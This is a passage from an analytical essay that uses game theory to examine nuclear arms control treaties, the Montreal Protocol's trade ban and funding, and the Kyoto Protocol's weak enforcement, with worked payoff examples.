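MIRVs also increased the reward for striking first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five missiles with one. The 308 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,080 warheads, enough on paper to attack 1,540 silos when the United States had 1,054.

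The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was almost sure to reject. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up with a technology the Americans had already tested. American officials did not want to give up their lead, and the talks were close to deadlock. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. If by then he would have preferred a ban to what had happened, the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, and the officials of 1970 had misjudged how bad mutual defection would be. They had compared a ban with keeping the American lead, which lasted only a few years.

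Critics of arms control often cite the Soviet buildup after 1972. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Moscow used American restraint on missile defence to expand its arsenal. Many American officials had expected limits on missile defence to slow the growth of offensive forces, but that did not happen. However, the United States was not limiting its warheads in those years, and it had deployed MIRVs first. The buildup therefore shows little about how Moscow would have responded to a warhead limit that applied to both sides.

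### Cuts in missiles and long-range warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries could keep the nuclear material from the warheads, similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and longer-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets.

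The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted the kind of inspections it had long refused. Earlier in 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped his demand that any deal also limit American missile defence research. Plous's perceptual dilemma predicts roughly this sequence of a concession, a response and then deep cuts, but a Soviet government that wanted different things from its predecessors could have acted the same way. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

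The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, addressed the weakness of the 1972 freeze by counting a set number of warheads for each type of missile. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads counted this way, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and it halved the Soviet Union's force of 308 large missiles. A second START treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia renounced it in 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty became final.

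New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. It was one warhead below the first limit and 160 missiles and bombers below the second, which suggests that only the warhead limit restrained it. Neither START nor New START limited short-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage.

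It is hard to tell whether the limits on long-range warheads were an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Inspections and satellites made large-scale cheating risky, so a state would have complied in either game.

### How many warheads the treaties removed

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83 percent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). The great majority of the decline happened in the 1990s, a point Kristensen and colleagues make in reply to officials, who often credit arms control agreements for it.

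According to figures the American government later declassified, its stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994, so about half was gone before START took effect that December. The United States made some of these cuts in anticipation of the treaty, which the two presidents had already signed. But START did not require either country to dismantle warheads, and it did not cover short-range weapons. In autumn 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range weapons, and Gorbachev responded within days with similar steps, although no treaty or inspections covered these weapons.

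The end of the rivalry therefore explains most of the fall in total warheads. The treaties did more to limit what each side kept ready to launch. They also removed particular kinds of missile and gave each government reliable figures about the other's forces.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, and no agreement has replaced its limits. President Putin had offered to keep observing them while the United States and Russia worked on a new framework. President Trump refused, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. Six months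 later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in new proposals (*How America's "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), gave no timetable.

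| January 2026 | All warheads | Available to the military | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 620 | up to 34 |

These estimates are from Kristensen and colleagues. The deployed totals exceed New START's limit of 1,550 partly because they include all the weapons at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently, so they are not evidence of a buildup since February. China's total was about 600 a year earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads.

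The United States could have refused Putin's offer even if it wanted verified restraint, because the offer concerned numerical limits and inspections had long since stopped. The refusal therefore does not establish deadlock. The position with China is clearer. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that on the morning of the summit Trump said China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. A freeze at present levels would leave the United States with about eight times as many warheads as China. Neither government has publicly offered terms that the other prefers to building. However, Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

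### Disarmament, stability or advantage

Whether this history counts as a success depends on what arms control is for. Maurer distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different theory of why wars start. People who blame arms industries and military interests for war want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which may mean keeping some weapons and banning others. Those who blame aggressive states want treaties that give peaceful states a military advantage. The 1972 launcher freeze failed as disarmament, and MIRVs undermined it as a source of stability. But an official seeking advantage could value it because it capped Soviet launchers while the United States added warheads.

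Sceptics doubt that arms control achieves much on its own, because hostile states will not sign away weapons they need and friendly states can cut theirs without a treaty. In the foreword to Dodge's paper, Keith Payne quotes the strategist Colin Gray's quip, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" The reductions of the 1990s and the failure to replace New START during the war in Ukraine both support this view. Dodge adds that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not set off the predicted arms race, and that the United States and Russia agreed on further cuts in 2002. But Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning the ban on land-based MIRVs.

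Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as an agreement reached when relations were tense, but it is a weak counterexample because relations were already improving when it was signed. New START is a stronger one. The United States and Russia signed it in a friendlier period, and both met its limits on schedule in February 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. The sceptics' argument does not account for the fact that a treaty can still restrain states after relations worsen.

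Vaynman (2026), who has identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that adversaries become more likely to sign one when political upheaval inside a country makes its rivals less sure how it will behave. In her account, states that expected a rival to cheat now see some chance that it will comply, and they take a risk on a treaty with intensive monitoring. States that had relied on informal understandings with a cooperative rival become less confident and hedge with a formal, lightly monitored agreement.

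An example with invented numbers shows how doubt can help. Suppose a state gains 4 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. Inspections lower the state's payoff by 1 in either case, because they expose some of its secrets, but they reduce the loss from cheating to 1. If the rival complies with probability q, the deal's expected payoff is 10q − 6 without inspections and 5q − 2 with them.

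| Chance that the rival complies | Without inspections | With inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −5 | −1.5 | No deal |
| 50 percent | −1 | 0.5 | Inspected deal |
| 90 percent | 3 | 2.5 | Restraint without inspections |

A state whose trust in its rival rises from 10 to 50 percent still doesn't trust it much, but an inspected treaty is now worth the risk.

Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and in Moscow Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran-Contra scandal. She acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce. Her theory is also hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what they wanted. She and Egel wrote in 2021 that the Soviet leadership had come to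 see less need for secrecy in the mid-1980s, which would have made inspections easier for it to accept at any level of trust.

### Which game, weapon by weapon

The superpowers were playing different games over different weapons, and sometimes the game changed within a few years.

| Weapon | Game that fits best | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The first atomic bombs, 1946 | Deadlock | Neither side offered simultaneous restraint |
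| Atmospheric tests after 1963 | Assurance game | Underground tests made restraint cheap |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Assurance game for some American officials, prisoner's dilemma for others | Soviet preferences are poorly documented |
| MIRVs | Deadlock in 1970, prisoner's dilemma in hindsight | The American offer may have been a bargaining position |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Assurance game or perceptual dilemma | The treaty collapsed in 2019 |
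| Short-range weapons, 1991 | Assurance game | The Soviet Union was falling apart and had its own reasons to withdraw them |
| Long-range warheads, 1991–2026 | Assurance game or repeated prisoner's dilemma | Monitoring made both predict compliance |

The end of New START may help to settle the last case. Both countries have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and the United States could also reactivate empty launchers (The Washington Times, 2026). If one country adds warheads while the other holds back, the treaty was probably keeping a prisoner's dilemma under control. If both stay near the old limits without inspections, the sceptics will have a good argument that New START capped forces neither side wanted to enlarge.

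## How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Most nuclear arms treaties bound two governments that could watch each other. Protecting the ozone layer looks more like the free-rider problem in the earlier ten-country example, yet every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) gives much of the credit to the treaty's design, which penalised countries for staying out and paid poor ones to join. Other scholars think many governments wanted to cut ozone-depleting chemicals anyway. If so, the treaty had much less free riding to overcome.

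### What the treaty required

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam because they do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything. That stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone (NOAA, 2026). A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

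The 1987 text covered five CFCs and, on a looser schedule, three related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could meet each limit ten years later if they stayed below that level in the meantime. Governments tightened the CFC limits twice in the next five years.

| Version of the treaty | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
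| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20 percent cut from 1993, 50 percent cut from 1998 | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 | End CFC use by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFC use by the start of 1996 | End CFC use by 2010 |

Before the treaty could take effect, at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had to ratify it, and it started in January 1989. Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and this binds all of them without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Barrett counts seven rounds of adjustment and amendment by 1998.

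### Limits, payments and a trade ban

The treaty limits each country's production of CFCs and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A limit on production alone would have let a member close its factories and buy the same chemicals from a non-member. Members could also have kept making CFCs for non-members if the treaty had limited only consumption. Barrett argues that limiting both reduces trade leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries without restrictions. Limiting both also makes joining more attractive, since a government has less reason to fear that its industry will lose business to foreign competitors.

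The cuts are also permanent. Barrett contrasts them with the Kyoto Protocol's first limits, which lasted five years, and thinks such short targets are unsuited to changing equipment that lasts for decades. A company deciding whether to build a factory for CFC substitutes wants to know that CFCs will not return to the market. Permanent cuts also avoid a known last round, which undermines restraint in repeated games.

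In the 1987 text, governments promised developing countries help but set up no fund to provide it. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. For example, if converting a refrigerator factory would cost $3 million more than continuing to use CFCs, the Fund can cover the $3 million. Rich countries pay into it in proportion to their assessed share of the United Nations budget. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined the Protocol.

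Barrett puts total contributions to the Fund at $2.27 billion by July 2007. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Fund now pays mainly for replacing two later families of chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they warm the climate, so the Kigali Amendment added them to the treaty in 2016.

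Barrett considers the ban on trade with non-members the main incentive to join and comply. It covers the chemicals themselves and products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty is exempt if it shows that it meets the same limits. Negotiators had also planned to extend the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts decided that this extension was impracticable, and members never adopted it.

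According to Barrett, members never had to impose even the trade restrictions they did adopt, because the threat was credible enough to work. A country that bars trade loses some business of its own, so it may be tempted not to carry out its threat. But these members had a reason to carry theirs out, because a ban would stop non-members from taking over the business that members had given up.

### A tipping point in numbers

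An example with invented numbers, in the style of Barrett's model, shows how a trade ban can change the game. It uses the ten countries from the earlier example, with the same benefit b of 1 but a cost c of 2.5. If all ten give up CFCs, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, but any one could gain 9 instead by dropping out.

Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading, and that each country loses t for every country on the other side of the barrier. A country is deciding whether to join when k of the other nine are already members. If it stays out, it loses trade with those k members, at a cost of tk. If it joins, it loses trade with the 9 − k countries still outside, at a cost of t(9 − k). Joining therefore changes its payoff by

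b − c + t(2k − 9).

With t = 0.5, this comes to k − 6. A country loses 6 by joining alone, breaks even if six others are members and gains 3 if all nine are. The tipping point is therefore six members. With t = 0.1, joining lowers a country's payoff by 0.6 even if all nine others are members, so a country never gains by joining.

In the notation used earlier, with the other nine countries acting together as the other side, the payoffs are as follows.

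| Loss per trading partner (t) | T: stay out while nine join | R: all ten join | P: nobody joins | S: join alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0 | −2.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0 | −6 | Assurance game |

*Earth stewardship*, citing Barrett, describes the same change and gives Montreal as an example of the cooperation it makes possible. The ban lowers T, the payoff from free riding, until it falls below R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The game becomes an assurance game once t passes 1.5/9, or about 0.17.

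The ban also makes S much worse, because the first country to join cuts itself off from nine trading partners, and it is still an equilibrium for no country to join. A harsher ban does not solve this problem, because the tipping point falls as t rises but never below 4.5. However large the loss, at least five of the nine others must be in before a country gains by joining.

The treaty could not take effect until enough countries had ratified it, and a rule like this can protect the first to join. If the limits and the trade ban apply only once seven of the ten countries have ratified, the first six risk nothing by ratifying. The seventh brings the treaty into force, which raises its own payoff from 0 to 7 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 3. After that, the eighth country gains 1 by joining, the ninth 2 and the tenth 3.

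Payments can make up for a weak trade ban. With t = 0.1, a country that receives a payment of 1 for joining is still 0.5 worse off before counting the ban's effect on trade. With the ban as well, joining is worthwhile once more than seven other countries are members. But some country has to provide the money and still gain from the treaty after paying. Ten identical countries cannot all receive more than they pay, so the countries that pay must have more to gain from an intact ozone layer, or lower costs, than the ones they pay.

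The assumption that both sides of the trade barrier lose equally is also unrealistic. Rich countries made most of the world's CFCs and bought many of the goods that contained them, so a small country outside the treaty stood to lose more than its trading partners inside. If an outsider loses 0.5 for each member it cannot trade with, but a member loses only 0.1 for each outsider, the tipping point falls from six to four. By the same reasoning, a large country that could make its own CFCs and sell refrigerators at home would have lost less by staying out.

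Barrett generalises from cases like this one in his slides for *The Paris Agreement*, arguing that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so treaties should rely on coordination. The contrast was less sharp in Montreal's case, because countries could coordinate on joining only if they believed that members would punish those that stayed out, which is a form of enforcement. The treaty's advantage was that the punishment protected members' own industries, which made the threat credible.

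### Did countries want to cut CFCs anyway?

The illustration assumes that each country's cost of acting, c, is greater than its own benefit, b, so no country would act alone. If b was in fact greater than c, each country had reason to act whatever the others did, which Oye calls harmony, and the trade ban was not needed to make them act.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made the best-known case for this view in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They modelled each country as choosing its emissions cuts in its own interest, taking other countries' cuts as given. They compared the model with changes in CFC emissions in 61 countries in the late 1980s. The cuts were consistent with countries acting in their own interest, and many countries had cut more than the treaty required. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty might be more a symbol than a real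 case of cooperation.

The evidence that countries would have cut CFCs without the treaty is strongest for the early, cheap cuts. The treaty required only a freeze from rich countries until 1993, so exceeding its requirements in 1989 was not difficult. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which it is unlikely to have done if the cost had exceeded its own benefit. But an aerosol maker can switch to another propellant more easily than a refrigerator maker can redesign its machines. If the first cuts cost a country 0.5 and the later ones 2.5, and each brings it a benefit of 1, it will make the first alone but need a treaty for the rest. We cannot tell from late-1980s data whether countries would have given up CFCs entirely without a treaty.

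Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, so companies that cut their use in the next two years may have been preparing for limits they knew were coming. If so, the treaty caused some of those cuts, and they aren't evidence that it was unnecessary.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the treaty's success to the position of the United States, whose own analysis found that the domestic benefits of controlling CFCs far exceeded the costs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which draws on his work, reports that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and for some influential ones even if they acted alone.

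These are two different findings, and only the one about unilateral action implies harmony. A government that compares a world with the treaty to a world without it is estimating Nb − c, which is also positive in a prisoner's dilemma (7.5 in the illustration). To decide whether to act alone, it has to estimate b − c, the net benefit of its own cuts if other countries' behaviour doesn't change. Sunstein's account therefore explains well why the United States acted and pressed others to do the same, but it explains less about countries that had smaller benefits or expected their refrigerator use to grow quickly.

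In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community" with convincing governments that the benefits were large. He uses the term for a network of experts who share a view of what causes a problem and a commitment to addressing it. Its members included atmospheric scientists and officials in the American government and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and Haas argues that they shaped the American position and then the negotiations. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, so they relied partly on expert judgment about incomplete evidence.

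Haas's account is compatible with either game. Experts who persuade a government that CFCs are more harmful raise its estimate of b. If the new estimate is above c, the government will act alone. If it is still below c, the government will want a treaty that binds others but will also be tempted to free ride on it. A challenge to Barrett would need evidence that experts raised estimates of b above c in the countries that were slow to join as well as in the United States.

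Barrett says conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. He still thinks the treaty mattered a great deal, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

### Testing a threat that members did not carry out

The history of the trade ban cannot settle this dispute. Members would have had nobody to use the ban against whether the threat of it persuaded every country to join or every country wanted to join anyway.

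The dates on which countries ratified the treaty are more useful. Ulrich Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) shows how to analyse them. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time, so countries may join one after another without influencing each other. Any influence changes the pace. Membership is a "strategic complement" if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, which speeds up ratification, and a "strategic substitute" if each new member gives the rest more reason to wait, which slows it down.

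Barrett's account requires memberships to be complements, at least for countries that the trade ban could hurt. This means that a country gains more from joining when more others have joined. In the illustration with t = 0.5, each additional member raises the gain from joining by 1. With no trade barrier, joining changes a country's payoff by −1.5 however many others have joined. If memberships were instead substitutes, so that a country gained less from joining as membership grew, that would be evidence against the tipping model. This could happen if each extra cut in emissions was worth less than the one before.

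Finding that countries' decisions to join were complements would support Barrett without proving that the trade ban was responsible. A government might also follow others because it did not want to be the last one outside, or because more members meant a larger market for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Several countries may also join at about the same time in response to the same event, such as a new scientific report or the creation of the Multilateral Fund. A researcher who did not account for such common causes would mistake their effects for countries' influence on one another.

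Countries that had doubts about joining provide better evidence, because those with a strong interest of their own would have joined under each explanation. China and India expected their use of refrigerators to grow, and neither signed in 1987, although the trade ban was already in the text. After governments agreed on the Fund in 1990, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The simplest explanation is that the trade threat alone was too weak to move China and India, two large countries with big home markets, and that money persuaded them to join. They may instead have known that they would eventually have to join, and held out because the rich countries were willing to pay. Either way, their refusal is evidence against harmony, because a country that gains from making cuts regardless of what others do has no need to wait for payment, though it might pretend otherwise to get some.

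South Korea is a better example of the trade ban's effect. Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), describes how it first expanded its own CFC production, then joined when it saw the disadvantage of losing access to Western markets. South Korea depended heavily on exports (a high t in the illustration), and it behaved as the tipping model predicts. One country is not much evidence, but the behaviour of countries like this can distinguish Barrett's explanation from Murdoch and Sandler's.

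Some temptation to defect also seems to have remained after the phase-out. Factories in China illegally produced CFC-11, a banned chemical, years after the 2010 deadline, so for some producers it was still cheaper than the substitutes. This does not mean the Chinese government wanted to cheat, since a state can prefer restraint even when some of its companies do not.

Different explanations therefore fit different groups of countries. Rich countries' early cuts look like harmony, much as Murdoch and Sandler, and also Sunstein, suggest. For developing countries with growing demand, the Fund probably mattered most, and a country whose costs it covered in full had little reason to stay out. The ban is the most plausible reason that exporters such as South Korea changed their decision. It may also have had an effect that membership lists don't show. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective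 action* points out that the trade rules stopped industries from moving to non-member countries while still selling to members. If investors took the rules seriously, they never built the factories that would have given those countries' governments a reason to stay out.

### Membership, phase-out and recovery

Twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty in 1987, and all United Nations members later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Most of what remains is HCFCs, which countries are still phasing out while also reducing HFCs, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes.

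The treaty has also slowed climate change, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full report is due at the end of 2026.

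Some more recent estimates put recovery later. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, reports that scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s if countries keep enforcing the treaty. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather and an especially strong ring of winds around the pole. It could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still contained as much ozone-depleting chemical as it did in 2000.

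The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals made as feedstock, meaning raw material that companies convert into other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Because the exemption applies to members as well as non-members, the trade ban gives no country a reason to reduce these emissions.

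## Why Kyoto's emission targets did not hold

In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Barrett reports that they had risen 32 percent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each promised to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 replaced such promises with legal limits for rich countries. Every country that remained bound by its limit to the end of the first period met it, at least on paper. But the United States never joined, Canada left, and global emissions kept rising.

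### What the treaty required

The protocol limited emissions of carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. Together they were to emit about 5 percent less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. The European Community accepted a cut of 8 percent, the United States 7, and Canada and Japan 6. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Negotiators expected later treaties to tighten the limits and extend them to poorer countries.

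A country could meet its limit by cutting emissions at home, buying unused allowances from another country with a limit, or earning credits by financing projects that cut emissions abroad. The Clean Development Mechanism gave credits for such projects in developing countries.

Like the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto could not take effect until enough countries had ratified it. It needed 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together produced 55 percent of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the treaty did not meet the emissions threshold until Russia ratified it in November 2004. Unlike Montreal, Kyoto had no trade ban, so countries outside the treaty had no more reason to join once it was in force than before.

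### Participation, compliance and deep cuts

Barrett thinks an effective climate treaty must get countries to join, get members to comply, and require deep cuts, all at once. A treaty can easily do one or two of these. Almost every country belongs to the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, the agreement under which governments negotiated Kyoto, and all of them comply with it. But it does not require anyone to cut emissions.

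Governments repeatedly eased one of Kyoto's problems by making another worse. After the American withdrawal, Canada and Japan worried about trade leakage and insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. This kept them in the treaty but reduced the cuts they had to make. Governments also lifted restrictions on emissions trading, which made compliance easier, but partly by letting countries buy allowances that the sellers would never have used. Tougher penalties might have weakened the treaty too, since a government that expects punishment for missing its target will ask for an easier one.

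*Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation* (Finus 2000) distinguishes free riders that stay outside a treaty from those that join and then break its terms. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) argues that the second kind can be harder to stop. A government decides at the start whether to join but decides every day whether to comply, and it can expect other members to keep their promises until they notice it has broken its own.

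### A coalition of three

Economists explain low participation with a model of self-enforcing agreements, which are treaties that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) sets out Barrett's basic version. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

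In the ten-country ozone example with b = 1 and c = 2.5 but no trade ban, no country gains by cutting alone, so outsiders never cut. With k members, one member's cut is worth k to the group, so the members cut only if k is more than 2.5.

| Number of members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left |

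A coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two stop cutting, because each cut would cost 2.5 and bring the pair only 2. The country that left then gets 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining as the fourth member. A coalition of four is not stable, because any member can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 by leaving, and the other three would keep cutting.

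The three members gain 0.5 each and the seven outsiders gain 3 each, for a total of 22.5. If all ten countries cooperated, each would gain 7.5, for a total of 75. Every outsider would prefer full cooperation, but none can bring it about by joining alone.

The stable number of members in this model is the first whole number above c/b. If the cost rises to 7.5, eight countries join, but full cooperation would now give each country only 2.5. More countries take part when there is less to gain from a treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, likewise found that the maximum number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

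In the model, a member stays because of a drastic threat that the other two would abandon their cuts if it left. But governments that have already passed climate laws and built wind farms might carry on regardless. The third country would then get 2 by leaving instead of 0.5, and even the coalition of three would break up. When the United States rejected Kyoto, the other governments relaxed the treaty's terms and went ahead with it.

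### A penalty that countries imposed on themselves

In 2001 governments agreed that any country exceeding its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in 2008–2012 would have to stay 130 tonnes below its next limit.

Governments had not yet negotiated those next limits, and each country had to agree to its own. Suppose a country would normally accept a limit of 900 million tonnes but owes 130 million from the first period. The penalty should lower its limit to 770 million. But if the country insists on a limit of 1,030 million, the penalty only lowers it to 900 million, which the country would have accepted anyway. Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty. The country could also miss its second target and carry the debt forward again, or refuse a second target altogether.

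The penalty was not legally binding either. Making it binding would have required an amendment ratified by at least three-quarters of the members, and the amendment would have bound only those that ratified it.

Members could also stop a country that broke its limit from trading allowances, but Barrett doubts they would have done this to a large trader. Excluding a big seller would raise the price for buyers, and excluding a big buyer would lower it for sellers. He contrasts this with a dispute over the 2002 American steel tariffs, in which the country breaking the rules did not set its own punishment. After the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

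The second period confirmed how easily countries could avoid further limits. In Doha in 2012, governments agreed to cut emissions to 18 percent below 1990 levels for 2013–2020. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) reports that the Doha amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Japan and Russia never ratified it.

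Canada had promised a 6 percent cut, but in 2005 its emissions were 25 percent above the 1990 level, not counting forests and other land use. The government that ratified the treaty had not adopted the policies needed to meet the target, and the next government abandoned it. In December 2011 Canada announced that it was withdrawing, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, shortly before the first period ended. Canada therefore never had to buy allowances to cover the gap, and the 30 percent penalty never applied. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites work by Hovi and colleagues, who argue that countries that have accepted deep cuts need a reason to stay in a treaty as well as a reason to comply with it.

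### Who met the targets

Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 kept their emissions within their limits, as Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. The other nine, which included Japan, Spain and Switzerland, bought or earned enough credits abroad to comply. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the average annual emissions that Kyoto capped, according to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016).

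Much of this success came from the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe after 1990. By 2005 Russia's emissions were 29 percent below their 1990 level and Ukraine's 55 percent below, though neither country was required to make any cut. Critics call the resulting surplus of allowances "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate that members beat their combined limit by 2.4 billion tonnes a year and that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this. Without it, the group would have beaten its limit by only 0.2 billion tonnes a year. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the original margin would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller. The group would still have met its limit with either change alone, but would have missed it with both.

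The financial crisis also helped lower emissions. Industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 7 percent in 2009, and *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2015) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the recession. Global emissions that year were still almost 40 percent higher than in 1990. China's emissions rose from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005 and about 11.47 billion in 2021, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?* (2022).

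### What the treaty changed

A country can meet its target even if the treaty caused no cuts. To find the treaty's effect, researchers must estimate what each country would have emitted without it, and they disagree about how to do this.

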